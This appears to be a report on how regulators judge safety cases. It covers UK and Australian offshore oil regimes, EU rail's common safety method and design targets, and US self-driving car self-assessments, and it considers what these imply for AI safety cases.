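ASSURANCE also had a stage in which the teams looked for hazards without doing calculations. No two teams used exactly the same method, yet all found the most serious accidents, and each also listed some that others had not. This supports letting companies choose how to look for hazards, especially if somebody compares the lists. But engineers have long experience of storing ammonia, and teams studying a new kind of AI system might agree less because they would have fewer past accidents to guide them.

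The hydrogen matrices are the closest parallel to a safety case that sorts risks into "low" and "high". They suggest that a regulator should define the categories before asking companies to use them. The Dutch experience is harder to apply, because the coloured books worked best for accidents with an established method of calculation. Without such a method, a regulator can still prescribe definitions and a list of hazards to consider, but has no trustworthy program to make compulsory. A floor like the banks' has the same difficulty, since it needs a standard method that gives an answer on the same scale. A regulator could use trials like the ammonia ones to check parts of an argument, such as how often a monitor catches a certain kind of misbehaviour, but could not test a catastrophe this way.

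Researchers could run a similar benchmark for AI by giving several teams the same model and test results and asking each to write a safety case. The organisers would need to collect the teams' definitions, hazard lists and assumptions as well as their verdicts. Otherwise they might find that the answers differed but be unable to explain why, as happened to the organisers of the first European benchmark.

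## How offshore regulators judge cases against common principles

British offshore operators use the kind of risk analysis that gave such different answers in the ASSURANCE project. Even so, a regulator has been deciding whether to accept their safety cases since the 1990s. It judges each case against the same published principles, and at no step in its procedure does it compare one operator's case with another's.

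The regulator is a partnership between the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which handles safety, and a government unit that handles environmental matters. Its principles come from HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006. An operator has to show that its management system will keep it within the law and that it has adequate audit arrangements. It also has to show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and acted to control them.

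The 36 principles mostly specify which questions operators must answer. For example, every operator must work out how long its temporary refuge would have to withstand fire, smoke and explosion, and show that it would last that long. HSE does not set the number of minutes.

Operators can also choose how to look for hazards. Some use checklists. Others use a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through the plant asking what would happen if, say, the pressure or flow in each part were too high or too low. An operator can assess risks in numbers, words or both, but it must explain why it chose that approach for each risk. The regulations specifically required quantitative risk assessment (QRA) until the government dropped that requirement in 2005. Risktec's *Deepwater aftermath* lists too much reliance on QRA, complexity and too little involvement of the workforce among the faults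 of early safety cases.

### From submission to acceptance

HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) allows 180 days to assess the safety case for a production platform and 90 days for an installation that does not produce oil or gas, such as a drilling rig.

1. By day 15, an assessment manager reviews the case and can return it if it has little chance of acceptance. Otherwise, the manager tells the specialists which parts to examine.
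2. By day 85, the specialists raise any problems with the operator as "assessment issues". They do not have to reassess information that HSE has already accepted.
3. By day 104, the operator responds formally. The specialists can send back an inadequate response.
4. By day 170, each specialist completes a standard template for their topic.
5. By day 175, the assessment manager recommends whether to accept the case.
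6. By day 180, a different official makes the decision.

HSE publishes its templates, which cover topics such as human factors, pipelines, corrosion and well engineering. On its safety cases web page, HSE asks operators to fill in at least the template for the initial review and strongly encourages them to complete the others. HSE reports that doing so speeds up assessment and improves the cases. The templates give every reviewer on a topic the same starting point, whatever methods the operator used.

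Reviewers can still disagree. HSE has a procedure for recording differences of professional judgement and another for "finely balanced" decisions. These records could help a later assessor treat a similar case the same way.

### ALARP in use

No operator can remove all risk, so HSE needs a way to decide when an operator has done enough. It divides risk into three regions. Risk in the highest region is unacceptable, and the cost of reducing it may be irrelevant. Risk in the lowest region is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Offshore operators have typically set the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per worker per year. The closer the risk is to that limit, the more rigorously the operator must show that it has taken every reasonable measure.

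An operator can often rely on established good practice. To reject a practicable safety measure because of its cost, the operator has to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose an operator could fit a faster shutdown valve for £1 million. It estimates that the valve would reduce the frequency of an explosion that kills 20 people from once in 1,000 years to once in 2,000. Over the platform's remaining 25 years, the valve would prevent 0.25 deaths on average, at a cost of £4 million per death prevented. HSE values a life at £1 million, but operators can reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so offshore operators typically multiply this figure by six. HSE regards the resulting £6 million as the minimum, so this operator would have to fit the valve.

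If another analyst thought the explosion was only a third as likely, the cost would be £12 million per death prevented, and the operator could argue against the valve. Teams in ASSURANCE often differed by much more than a factor of three. HSE therefore wants operators to use cost-benefit analysis cautiously, in support of engineering arguments. If good practice or engineering judgement favours a measure, an operator that uses QRA to reject it must explain why in detail.

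The principles also rule out some ways of calculating risk that make it look smaller than it is. Operators must not divide a substantial risk into so many parts that each looks trivial. They must pay particular attention to workers whose risk is well above the installation's average. If people visit an installation only occasionally, the operator should calculate the risk for a full year on board. For example, someone who spends a tenth of the year on a platform might have a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying there that year, which is well within the limit, but the risk for a full year on board would be 1 in 500.

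After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, American critics of the British system attacked its upper limit on risk as an allowable death rate of one in every thousand workers, according to Hazards' *The UK is courting an offshore disaster* (2011). Britain had the equivalent of about 22,000 full-time offshore workers in 2021, so if all of them faced that risk, about 22 would die each year. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) counts four deaths in the ten years to 2021, excluding deaths on helicopter flights. So in ordinary years, the limit matters much less than the ALARP test. But one disaster can raise the average a lot. Piper Alpha alone killed as many people as would die in seven or eight years at the limit.

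The table summarises what the British system fixes and what it leaves open.

| Part of the system | The same for everyone | Up to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the case | The topics it must cover | The argument on each topic |
| Finding hazards | A systematic search for all foreseeable major accidents | The search method |
| Estimating risk | An explanation of the method and its uncertainty | Numbers, words or both, and any risk model |
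| Deciding what is enough | The ALARP test | The safety measures, and how to justify them |
| HSE's review | Principles, templates and deadlines | Whether to fill in most of the templates in advance |
| Inspection | Topic guides and a scoring scale | How to meet the standard |

HSE can hold every operator to the same standard by judging their safety cases against common principles. But it could not reliably rank two platforms by their estimated risk, because the operators may have used different models.

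### How Australia samples its cases

Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, also accepts or rejects each case separately, but it is open about examining only parts of each case in detail. Under its *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025), assessors first check that the case is appropriate to the installation and contains everything the regulations require. They always look in detail at whether the operator has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident, chosen the measures needed to make the risk ALARP, and consulted the workforce. For a new case or a five-yearly revision, they normally also examine at least three topics in depth. Where possible, at least two of these are specific major accidents, such as a blowout.

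Suppose a case covers 12 topics and has a serious flaw in one. An assessor who picked three topics at random would have a 25% chance of picking the flawed one. If three topics had serious flaws, the chance of picking at least one would be 62%. NOPSEMA can do better because it chooses topics partly by level of risk, uncertainty, new technology and past inspections. An operator that does not know which topics NOPSEMA will pick also has a reason to prepare all of them well. But NOPSEMA may have examined quite different parts of two accepted cases, so knowing that both were accepted is little help in judging which is better.

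Under the policy, assessors should also generally assume that the operator's information is correct. This saves time, but unless someone inspects the equipment, assessors would not catch a mistake like the one in the Nimrod safety case, which relied on a fire suppression system that did not exist.

NOPSEMA is strict with operators that cannot complete their own argument. It normally asks for further written information at most twice for a new case and once for a revision. If NOPSEMA still cannot accept the case, it prefers to reject it rather than ask again or attach conditions. This practice is close to Eaton's principle that a regulator should not repair a case it has to judge. The operator normally has up to 180 days to change and resubmit a new case before NOPSEMA rejects it for good.

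### Checks after acceptance

In Britain, a verifier appointed by the operator but independent of its work on the equipment must check that safety-critical parts, such as gas detectors and shutdown valves, are suitable and in good condition. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require the operator's written scheme for these checks to cover how and how often to examine and test the equipment, and how to record the findings and any repairs. The findings must also reach a suitable level of the operator's management.

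The verifier can discover that a valve does not close, even if the argument for relying on it was good. Verification has not prevented every problem, though. Minutes of a November meeting between regulators, companies and unions record that HSE was worried about the performance of offshore firefighting systems (Wilson, 2025). HSE had taken enforcement action and was discussing the problem with the verifiers.

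HSE also sends its own inspectors, who use published guides to score operators on topics such as maintenance. In 2021, 26% of their 332 scores were "poor", "very poor" or "unacceptable", down from about a third in 2020. In 2024, the share was 30% of 477 scores (Majid, *HSE highlights ‘inadequate’ offshore isolation practices*). Inspectors found 616 breaches on 102 installations that year and issued 21 improvement notices and two prohibition notices (Moore, 2025, *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards*).

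HSE inspects operators with poorer performance more often and in greater depth, so these percentages give them extra weight and do not measure the safety of the whole industry. A percentage could rise because operators got worse or because HSE got better at finding the poor performers. Still, every installation that inspectors visited while it was operating should have had an accepted safety case, so acceptance does not ensure that the operator follows good practice.

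One common problem is poor isolation. Isolation means sealing off part of the plant from oil, gas and pressure before people work on it. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) reports that most operators' procedures broadly follow its guidance, but people do not follow the procedures. Some companies' own standards also fall below the guidance. Reading the safety case might reveal the low standards, but probably not the failure to follow procedures.

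Shell's Penguins platform shows how a known hazard can go uncorrected through the whole process. In April 2025, less than three months after starting up, the platform released 95 kilograms of gas. HSE then identified "unsuitable plant design" in a system that sent liquids from the vents into open drains. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Shell advised to change ‘unsuitable’ North Sea platform design* (2026), a source involved with the design team said that a 2018 hazard and operability study had recommended changing the drains, which Shell did not deny.

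If the source is right, the method of finding hazards worked but the company failed to act on the result, so prescribing a different method would not have helped. HSE could instead require every safety case to list the recommendations that the company had rejected or not yet carried out, and give reasons.

HSE sometimes compares operators, but with simpler measures than the risk estimates in their safety cases. Wilson's minutes mention a "red category" for the duty holders and installations that perform worst on overdue maintenance. Hours of overdue maintenance are easier to compare than estimates of how often explosions will occur on a platform, although overdue critical repairs matter more than overdue painting.

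HSE has also chosen not to compare operators when it could have. Between 2022 and 2024, a dedicated core team inspected 13 operators' leadership on major hazards, partly so that HSE could compare performance consistently. But SAFTENG's *Process Safety Leadership Assessment (UK's HSE Energy Division)* reports that HSE did not score the operators or benchmark them against one another.

### What has happened to accidents and leaks

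The safety case regulations took effect in May 1993, and HSE had accepted a case for every installation by November 1995. In the foreword to the 2006 principles, the head of HSE's offshore division wrote that incidents had fallen and that the regulations had played a significant part. The second claim is hard to test because the data sets of oil and gas releases listed on HSE's *Offshore statistics* page begin in 1992, leaving almost no baseline from before the regulations.

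For more recent years, the trend depends on the measure, as these figures from HSE's 2021 report show.

| Measure | 2012 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas releases | 105 | 91 |
| Releases for every million barrels of daily production | 67 | 67 |
| Releases classed as significant or major | 47 | 16 |
| Reported injuries per 100,000 workers | 469 | 317 |

Between 2012 and 2021, the number of releases fell by 13%, but production fell too, so the number of releases per unit of production was the same in both years. Releases classed as significant or major fell by two-thirds, which is more encouraging because these are the most likely to lead to a disaster. But part of that fall may come from changes in classification. In 2021, HSE listed 22 releases separately because they did not come from the production process (a diesel spill, for example), and it listed none that way in 2012.

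There were 92 releases in 2024, about as many as in 2021. Wilson's minutes refer to declining performance over the previous couple of years, and HSE expected the decline to stop in 2025 if the results for the first nine months held up.

Even counts of major releases can differ. The *Health & Safety* page of OEUK, the industry's trade body, reports that 2024 was the fifth year in a row without one, but HSE's provisional figures include one in 2021. HSE may since have reclassified it. Operators also have to report their own releases, and OMAHAC (2025), the minutes of an earlier meeting of the same committee, records evidence that some were not doing so correctly. A regulator that compared operators by reported releases could therefore penalise those that report honestly.

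### Leveson and Wilkinson on accident rates

In a 2011 paper criticising safety cases, Leveson wrote that some industries that had adopted them "have experienced much higher accident rates", and gave offshore oil and gas as an example. Wilkinson replied that Leveson had given no source and that published North Sea data did not support the claim. He had a stake in the argument because he had been a regulator in Britain and later led the design of Australia's regulatory agency.

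Leveson's claim would be weak evidence against safety cases even if it were true, because governments tend to require safety cases in industries that are already dangerous. Offshore platforms could have more accidents than other workplaces and still be safer than they would be without safety cases.

But the data Wilkinson points to cannot show that safety cases work either because, as he notes, they begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started. He also warns against using ordinary injury rates, because these do not correlate with how well a company prevents fires and explosions. A company might cut its injury rate by preventing falls on the stairs without making an explosion any less likely.

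Disasters are the most relevant outcome, but they are too rare to show whether safety cases prevent them. Britain has not had another offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. But if such disasters would have happened once every 30 years on average without safety cases, there would still have been about a one in three chance of having none in the 33 years since 1993.

Wilkinson thinks Leveson should have quoted more from a 2003 review for HSE by the consultancy Vectra. The review found good support for the idea that safety cases had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some organisations had never examined their operations so systematically before writing one. Views on whether safety cases improved safety culture were more mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. This evidence of perceived benefits gives some support to the idea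 that safety cases help companies understand their hazards, but it does not show how many accidents they prevent.

Researchers might learn more from the period when the regime began. HSE accepted the first cases at different times up to November 1995, so researchers could check whether each installation's releases declined around the time its operator prepared its case. The results would still be hard to interpret, because operators had been making changes since Piper Alpha.

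The British record is consistent with safety cases having helped, and gives no good reason to think they made offshore work more dangerous. It does not show that they worked better than well-enforced prescriptive rules would have.

### The American debate after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* describes how the disaster led to calls for the United States to replace its prescriptive offshore rules with something closer to the British system. The national commission that investigated the disaster recommended an approach similar to safety cases.

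Opponents thought the British system was too secretive and trusted oil companies too much. Some of the industry's statements may have added to their suspicion. *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011) quotes the head of the British industry's trade body calling an EU proposal for centralised, prescriptive safety rules "deeply worrying". Leveson's doubts about staffing also counted against the British system.

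Another obstacle was that federal agencies had to weigh the costs and benefits of major new rules. Suppose a disaster costs $40 billion and happens once every 30 years on average, and a safety case rule would cost $200 million a year. The rule would pay for itself if it made disasters at least 15% less likely. But the British record can't show whether the reduction would be 5%, 15% or 50%.

Hopkins, who supports safety cases, wrote a paper on this problem for the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents. He pointed out that the presidential order on regulation recognises that some costs and benefits are hard to quantify, so an agency may need to discuss them in words. An agency could therefore have tried to justify a safety case rule without a precise estimate, but the rule would have been harder to defend against companies that objected to the cost.

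The United States requires offshore operators to have a safety and environmental management system, which includes hazard analysis and audits. American operators therefore do some of the same work as British ones, but they do not need the regulator to accept a safety case before they start production.

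## How European rail limits the choice to three methods

The operator of a British oil platform only has to convince British authorities, because the platform stays in British waters. Trains can cross borders, and manufacturers usually want to sell the same design in several countries, so European rail had to decide when one country should accept a safety argument that another has already accepted.

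Safety arguments made for one country did not transfer well to another, partly because countries applied different tests. The European rail standard EN 50126, first published in 1999, gave three national tests as examples. Britain required risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). France required a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. Germany required that a new system not noticeably raise the death rate of children aged 5 to 15, the age group least likely to die. A manufacturer could prove that its signalling was as safe as the French system it replaced without considering whether a further safety measure was worth the cost, which a British regulator would ask.

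Many railway companies had not made any safety argument. Jovicic (2018) explains in *Report on the Return of Experience (REX)* that a company could once operate by complying with established national rules and standards. Complying with one country's rules is little help in a country with different ones.

### Britain gives up railway safety cases

In 2004 the EU adopted a rail safety directive that called for common safety methods and required train operators to hold safety certificates. Britain put the directive into law through the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006. Until then, train operators and the company that ran the track had each needed an accepted safety case. Since 2006, train operators have needed a safety certificate instead, and infrastructure managers a safety authorisation. To get either, a company must show that it has a suitable safety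 management system, meaning arrangements for tasks such as finding hazards, training staff and investigating accidents.

Under the directive, one part of an operator's certificate was valid throughout the EU and another covered the particular network. This division was possible because a company can train and supervise drivers in much the same way in two countries. A certificate reveals less about the risk on any one line than a safety case does, because one written for running trains through a particular junction depends on that junction.

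The 2006 change ended safety cases for whole railway companies, but suppliers still write them for new equipment such as signalling.

New Zealand had just taken the opposite approach with its Railways Act 2005, which required operators to have a safety case approved by the regulator. Ballantyne's *A Rail Tale* (2017) describes the following decade from inside that regulator, which made little use of the safety cases and instead mechanically audited every operator's activities. Small operators, some run by hobbyists, still wanted the regulator to tell them exactly how to comply. Changing the document a company submits may therefore make little difference if regulators and companies keep working as before.

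### The common method step by step

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* sets out the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment. It replaced a 2009 version and has applied since May 2015. It covers changes to the railway, which may be technical (a new train), operational (a new procedure for drivers) or organisational (a merger of two maintenance teams). The company making the change is responsible for the following steps.

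1. It decides whether the change affects safety and, if so, whether the change is significant. There are six criteria: the worst credible result of a failure, novelty, complexity, how hard the change would be to monitor, how hard it would be to reverse, and how it adds to other recent changes that the company judged not significant. If the change is not significant, the company only has to keep a record that justifies this decision.
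2. It defines the system, including its purpose, functions, boundaries, surroundings, existing safety measures and the assumptions behind the assessment.
3. A competent team lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard in a hazard record. It can set aside hazards whose risk is so small that no further measure would be reasonable, but their combined risk must stay below a defined share of the total.
4. It shows that the risk from each remaining hazard is acceptable, using a code of practice, a comparison with a similar system (called a reference system) or an explicit estimate of the risk.
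5. It demonstrates that the system meets the safety requirements that came out of step 4.
6. An independent assessor reports on the process and the results, and the company declares in writing that it has controlled all the hazards it identified.

The company can use a different method for each hazard, and the assessor is not allowed to tell it which to use. This resembles the fixed structure with free methods described earlier, except that the company has only three methods to choose from. Each method is still broad, because an explicit estimate can be in words or numbers, and a company can keep its existing risk assessment tools if they are compatible with the regulation and meet certain conditions.

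### One hazard, three routes

Suppose a manufacturer is designing a commuter train, and one of the hazards is that a door opens while the train is moving.

The manufacturer could first look for a code of practice, such as a European standard for train doors. The code must be widely recognised in the rail industry, relevant to this hazard and available to the assessor. If the doors comply with it, the risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis. If the doors lock in a way the standard does not allow, the manufacturer must show that its own design is at least as safe.

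The manufacturer could instead compare the doors with those on an older train. That train must have proved acceptably safe in use, and it must still qualify for approval in the country where the new train will run. It must also have similar functions and connections to other equipment, and work in similar operating and environmental conditions. If the older train stopped once an hour and the new one will stop every three minutes, the new train's doors will open and close far more often, so the manufacturer would have to address that difference separately.

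If neither route covers the hazard, the manufacturer has to estimate the risk explicitly. The regulation provides two design targets for failures of electrical and electronic systems. If a failure meets its target, the manufacturer doesn't have to reduce the risk further, provided that it also controls design faults and passes on any conditions for safe use.

| Accident the failure could directly cause | Typical harm | Target for the failure | Equivalent to one failure in |
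|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many people affected and several deaths | At most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour | 1 billion hours |
| Critical | Very few people affected and at least one death | At most 10⁻⁷ per operating hour | 10 million hours |

If 1,000 trains each run for 5,000 hours a year, the fleet runs for 5 million hours a year. It would have a failure about once in 200 years at the first target rate, and about once every two years at the second.

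Even with no failures, the fleet would have to run for about 600 years to show with 95% confidence that it meets the stricter target, a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, so engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose two independent circuits keep the door locked, each fails about once in 100,000 hours, and the door can open only if both have failed. The train detects a failed circuit within an hour and takes the door out of use. Together the circuits fail about twice in 100,000 hours, and after each failure the chance that the other circuit fails within the next hour is 1 in 100,000. The door therefore opens at a rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets both targets.

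If the train took 100 hours to detect a failed circuit, the rate would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which meets the target for a critical accident but misses the target for a catastrophic one by a factor of 20. The manufacturer would then have to decide which kind of accident an open door causes, since one passenger might fall out, or several if the train were crowded. The regulation requires companies to use the most credible unsafe consequence, but two manufacturers with identical circuits could still disagree about which accident that is, and only the one that chose the catastrophic accident would have to improve its design. *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems* (2017), from the European Union Agency for Railways, takes 139 pages to explain how to apply the targets.

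The calculation also assumes that the circuits fail independently, but they could fail together if both run the same faulty software. The company must therefore control such faults through recognised safety and quality processes, as well as meeting the target. The targets do not apply to purely mechanical parts, so the manufacturer would need another argument for the door's latch.

Depending on which of the three methods a manufacturer uses, it can claim that the same door complies with a standard, that it is as safe as an older door, or that it fails less often than a stated rate. A regulator can accept any of these claims, but can't use the first two to tell which of two manufacturers' doors is safer. It could compare two calculated failure rates if both were for the same kind of failure.

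Under the regulation, minor changes in the assumptions behind an explicit estimate must also not lead to significantly different safety requirements. Many of the ammonia risk estimates in the ASSURANCE project would probably not have met this condition.

### The assessor and mutual recognition

The company normally appoints its own assessor, which can be part of the same company if it meets the independence requirements. A national accreditation body or another national authority must have confirmed the assessor's competence, unless the assessor is the national safety authority. The assessor has to understand the change, examine the company's safety and quality processes, and check how the company applied them. Its report must set out the assessment's scope, limits and conclusions, and any breaches of the regulation.

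The company decides what to do about the assessor's report, and the assessor can't veto the change. If the company disagrees with any part of the report, it must explain why in writing. Where the report supports an application for approval, the national safety authority may ask for more checks or risk analyses only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. An offshore operator, by contrast, has to persuade HSE to accept its case.

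These limits on the national authority make it easier to sell the same equipment abroad. Once a system has been through the process, no other assessor may question the report, provided that the new use has the same functions, operating conditions and environment, and that the first assessment applied equivalent criteria for acceptable risk. If the commuter train had been approved for southern Spain and a Norwegian railway wanted to buy it, an assessor in Norway could ask whether ice would stop the doors from locking, but could not reassess whether the door circuits were adequate in Spain.

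Mutual recognition therefore needs a simpler comparison than ranking does. It requires deciding whether the two uses are alike enough for the first report to apply to both, not whether the Spanish train is safer than a Norwegian one. That decision depends on how well the company described the system and its assumptions.

The design targets support the same aim by limiting how strict a target a country can normally demand when it recognises another country's assessment. A country can adopt a stricter target through a formal national rule if it needs one to maintain its existing level of safety. A company can use a less strict target if it shows that safety will not fall below the existing level.

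### A standard layout for signalling

Signalling suppliers have a more detailed structure to follow. The European standard EN 50129 divides a safety case for electronic signalling into six parts:

1. a definition of the system, including its exact version
2. a report on quality management, meaning how the supplier prevented mistakes in design and manufacture
3. a report on safety management, including the hazard record and the safety checks during development
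4. a technical safety report, which explains why the design is safe
5. references to any other safety cases that this one depends on
6. a conclusion.

The technical report has its own standard headings, which cover whether the system works correctly, what happens when parts of it fail, how outside influences such as heat or electrical interference affect it, the conditions users must observe, and the results of safety tests under operational conditions.

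The standard also separates general claims about a product from claims about its use in one place. For an axle counter, which counts wheels to tell whether a train has left a section of track, one safety case can cover the device itself, a second its use on a certain type of line, and a third its installation at a particular station. A supplier that sells to ten countries can reuse the first case in all of them. An assessor in the tenth country can then concentrate on the local installation and check that it meets the conditions in the first case.

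Jovicic reports that the quality and content of EN 50129 safety cases vary a lot between companies, and even between projects in the same company, despite the common layout. But companies that understand risk assessment well tend to use the standard, and they generally document their assumptions better than others.

### What happened in practice

Jovicic's report presents a survey by ERA of experience with the common method. ERA advises the Commission on whether to revise the method. It contacted 115 national safety authorities, independent assessors and bodies that certify maintenance companies. Only 38 replied, including 12 of the 28 safety authorities, although all 28 were legally obliged to help. Most of the evidence about companies therefore comes from those who check them. Assessors also have a commercial interest in saying that companies should use assessors more.

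At the first step, which decides whether a change must go through the full method, the companies surveyed classed only 2% to 5% of their changes as significant. Jovicic concludes that companies were misusing this test to avoid the formal process and the cost of an assessor. People in the same company could also reach different decisions about the same change, and the written reasons were usually poor or missing.

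Most changes to a railway may well be minor, so a low percentage does not prove misuse. But a few established railway companies treated almost every safety-related change as significant, so companies were applying the test very differently. Some respondents wanted a list of changes that always count as significant, while others wanted an assessor to check the decision itself.

When companies did use the method, they preferred codes of practice. They used reference systems less and explicit estimation least, because they thought explicit estimation took the most work and expertise. In signalling, however, they preferred explicit estimation, and they also used it for innovative technology. The regulation does not rank the three routes, but many companies believed they had to try them in the order it lists them.

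Many used the easier routes carelessly, often forgetting to check that a code was relevant to the hazard or that an older system would still qualify for approval. The two respondents who gave figures said that even among explicit estimates, 90% were in words and only 10% in numbers. The design targets, the part of the method that makes claims easiest to compare, therefore seem to have affected only a small share of changes.

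Companies often did the risk assessment at the end of a project, too late to influence the design. Jovicic describes some of the results as "cosmetic" paperwork. Assessors who arrived that late could object to a design choice, but the company would rarely change it.

### Uneven assessors and closed borders

By December 2018, ERA's database listed 86 assessors. Some safety authorities thought the quality of assessments was too low, however a country had vetted its assessors. ERA tried to have the national bodies that recognise assessors review one another's work. The only volunteer for a trial withdrew, and Jovicic recommended putting the project on hold.

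The way companies choose an assessor may make this worse. Companies often chose mainly on price, particularly public companies that had to invite bids and companies with little experience of risk assessment. Some assessors suspected that very cheap competitors hardly checked whether systems met their safety requirements, though they had no proof. A few respondents had seen a company replace its assessor partway through because it did not like the conclusions, but most said this almost never happened.

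Acceptance across borders was also incomplete. Some national authorities refused foreign assessors who could not show that they knew the country's own rules. The drafters of the regulation had deliberately left out that condition, and ERA believes national law can't add it back. Companies mostly preferred domestic assessors anyway, mainly because of language. Some large companies limited what their assessor could examine, then asked for the report not to mention the limits so that other countries would recognise it more widely, which meant that a foreign authority accepting the report would be relying on checks that nobody had made.

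Jovicic estimates that at most 10% to 15% of train operators, infrastructure managers and maintenance companies understood the method and applied it correctly, although the share was probably much higher among manufacturers. Jovicic still concludes that the method is effective, because it worked for those companies and the others had not had enough time to learn it. That is reasonable, but the companies that succeeded were mostly large and already experienced in managing risk, so they might have done well with another method too. A common method also can't make claims comparable across an industry if most of the industry misapplies it.

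ERA has since tried to make assessments more uniform by giving assessors a common template for their reports, in *AsBo Recommendation For Use Nr 02* (2023). A wider revision may follow. Michiels and Spanhoff's *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review* (2025) sets out a vision for reviewing the common safety methods, and the Commission has presented a draft mandate for ERA to carry out a review, according to *Rapport RISC 109* from Sweden's transport agency, Transportstyrelsen.

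The EU has also reduced the need for national authorities to trust one another. *Revision of the European Union Agency for Railways Regulation*, a March 2026 position paper by the railway companies' association CER, describes ERA as the body in charge of authorising vehicles and issuing single safety certificates. A manufacturer that wants to run a train in several countries can apply to ERA instead of to each country in turn, though ERA still consults the national authorities about their own rules.

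## How self-driving car developers have reported on safety

American developers of self-driving cars have had much more freedom in how they describe their safety to the public than European rail companies, which can choose among three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable. In September 2017 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, invited developers to publish Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments (VSSAs) on twelve topics and let them decide how to address each one. Enough VSSAs have now been published to see whether companies that can report however they like do so in comparable ways.

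### Twelve topics and no set format

The table lists the twelve topics, which NHTSA calls safety elements. The hours come from NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), which estimates how long a company needs to write each part.

| Element | What the company describes | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | How it designs the system to avoid unreasonable risks | 30 |
| Operational design domain | The roads, speeds, weather and times of day the system can handle | 25 |
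| Object and event detection and response | How the car notices and reacts to other road users and hazards | 45 |
| Fallback | What the car does when something goes wrong | 90 |
| Validation methods | How the company tests the system | 90 |
| Human machine interface | How the car communicates with people inside and outside it | 25 |
| Vehicle cybersecurity | How it keeps attackers out | 25 |
| Crashworthiness | How the car protects people in a crash | 25 |
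| Post-crash behaviour | How the car returns to a safe state after a crash | 25 |
| Data recording | What it records, so that investigators can reconstruct a crash | 90 |
| Consumer education and training | How it teaches staff, dealers and customers about the system | 45 |
| Federal, state and local laws | How the car obeys traffic law | 85 |

The total of 600 hours, or about $70,600 in wages, covers summarizing the company's safety work but not doing that work. NHTSA asked for concise information, told companies to leave out business secrets, and wrote a sample template for only one element.

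NHTSA's guidance sets no pass marks. For validation, it suggests some combination of simulation, track tests and public road tests, done by the company or an independent body. One company could describe its simulations and another its track tests, and both would have covered validation. NHTSA said in 2017 that no single standard existed for judging companies' methods, and that each company was "free to be creative and innovative".

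### How many companies have published

Consumer Watchdog's *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* reported that only Waymo had published a voluntary safety self-assessment (VSSA) by the end of 2017. At about that time, 49 companies had permits to test self-driving cars in California. In *Perspective on Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments*, Williams (2019), an NHTSA official, counted 16 VSSAs published by June 2019. In October 2024, NHTSA listed 59 companies in the field and found that 27 of them had published at least one.

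In August 2026, NHTSA's index listed 26 companies and, separately, nine whose links NHTSA had removed because they no longer worked. Five of the 16 documents from June 2019, including Uber's, are among those dead links. A joint document from Mercedes-Benz and Bosch and one that BMW published in 2020 are on neither list. Tesla is also absent, although it has run a robotaxi service in Texas since 2025. The index still includes Apple, which gave up its car project in 2024.

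Companies published about nine VSSAs a year until June 2019. The lists together show at least 21 more in the seven years since then, or about three a year. NHTSA used to expect 20 a year but cut its estimate to four in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

In 2017 NHTSA assumed that companies would want to update their VSSAs. In 2025 it knew of none that had updated a full VSSA, though two had added an appendix. Its records may be incomplete, because Waymo issued a new edition in 2021, and the agency's table dates only two VSSAs to 2018 and 2019, although Williams had already counted 16 by then. Even if a few companies have issued new editions, many VSSAs describe software that is several years old.

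### Four companies on the same element

No published study seems to score every VSSA on the same questions. Williams reported that some companies took a basic approach while others discussed each element at length. The Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress* found that VSSAs had generally become more informative over time. The headings have stayed much the same. BMW covered all twelve elements, although it changed their order and some of their names.

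Williams also showed what four companies had written about fallback, without naming them. The table summarises the four passages.

| Company | What goes wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A collision, or a critical fault in the safety controller | Turns on the hazard lights and horn, keeps the steering where it was and brakes steadily to a stop |
| 2 | A malfunction, which the car's diagnostics assess | Drives more slowly, or pulls over and stops |
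| 3 | Anything from a minor to a serious fault | Notes minor faults for later; for serious ones, stops at a point nearby, on the shoulder or immediately |
| 4 | A system failure, such as a broken sensor | Pulls over along a path it calculated before the failure |

All four companies say that their cars can stop by themselves. Company 1's car would stop in its lane on a straight road, while the others can pull over. This doesn't show that the other cars are safer, because Company 1 is describing a more serious fault. If the safety controller failed in Company 4's car, it might also have to stop in its lane.

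None of the passages includes a number. Company 1 says its car "applies a constant deceleration" but does not give the rate. From 40 miles per hour, a car that slows by 2 metres per second every second takes 9 seconds and 80 metres to stop. At 6 metres per second every second, it stops in 3 seconds and 27 metres. The gentler stop gives drivers behind more time to react but leaves the faulty car moving for longer.

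BMW's document has a similar gap. It covers a system that drives on motorways and gives the driver "several seconds" to take over when asked. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 110 metres in 4 seconds and 270 metres in 10.

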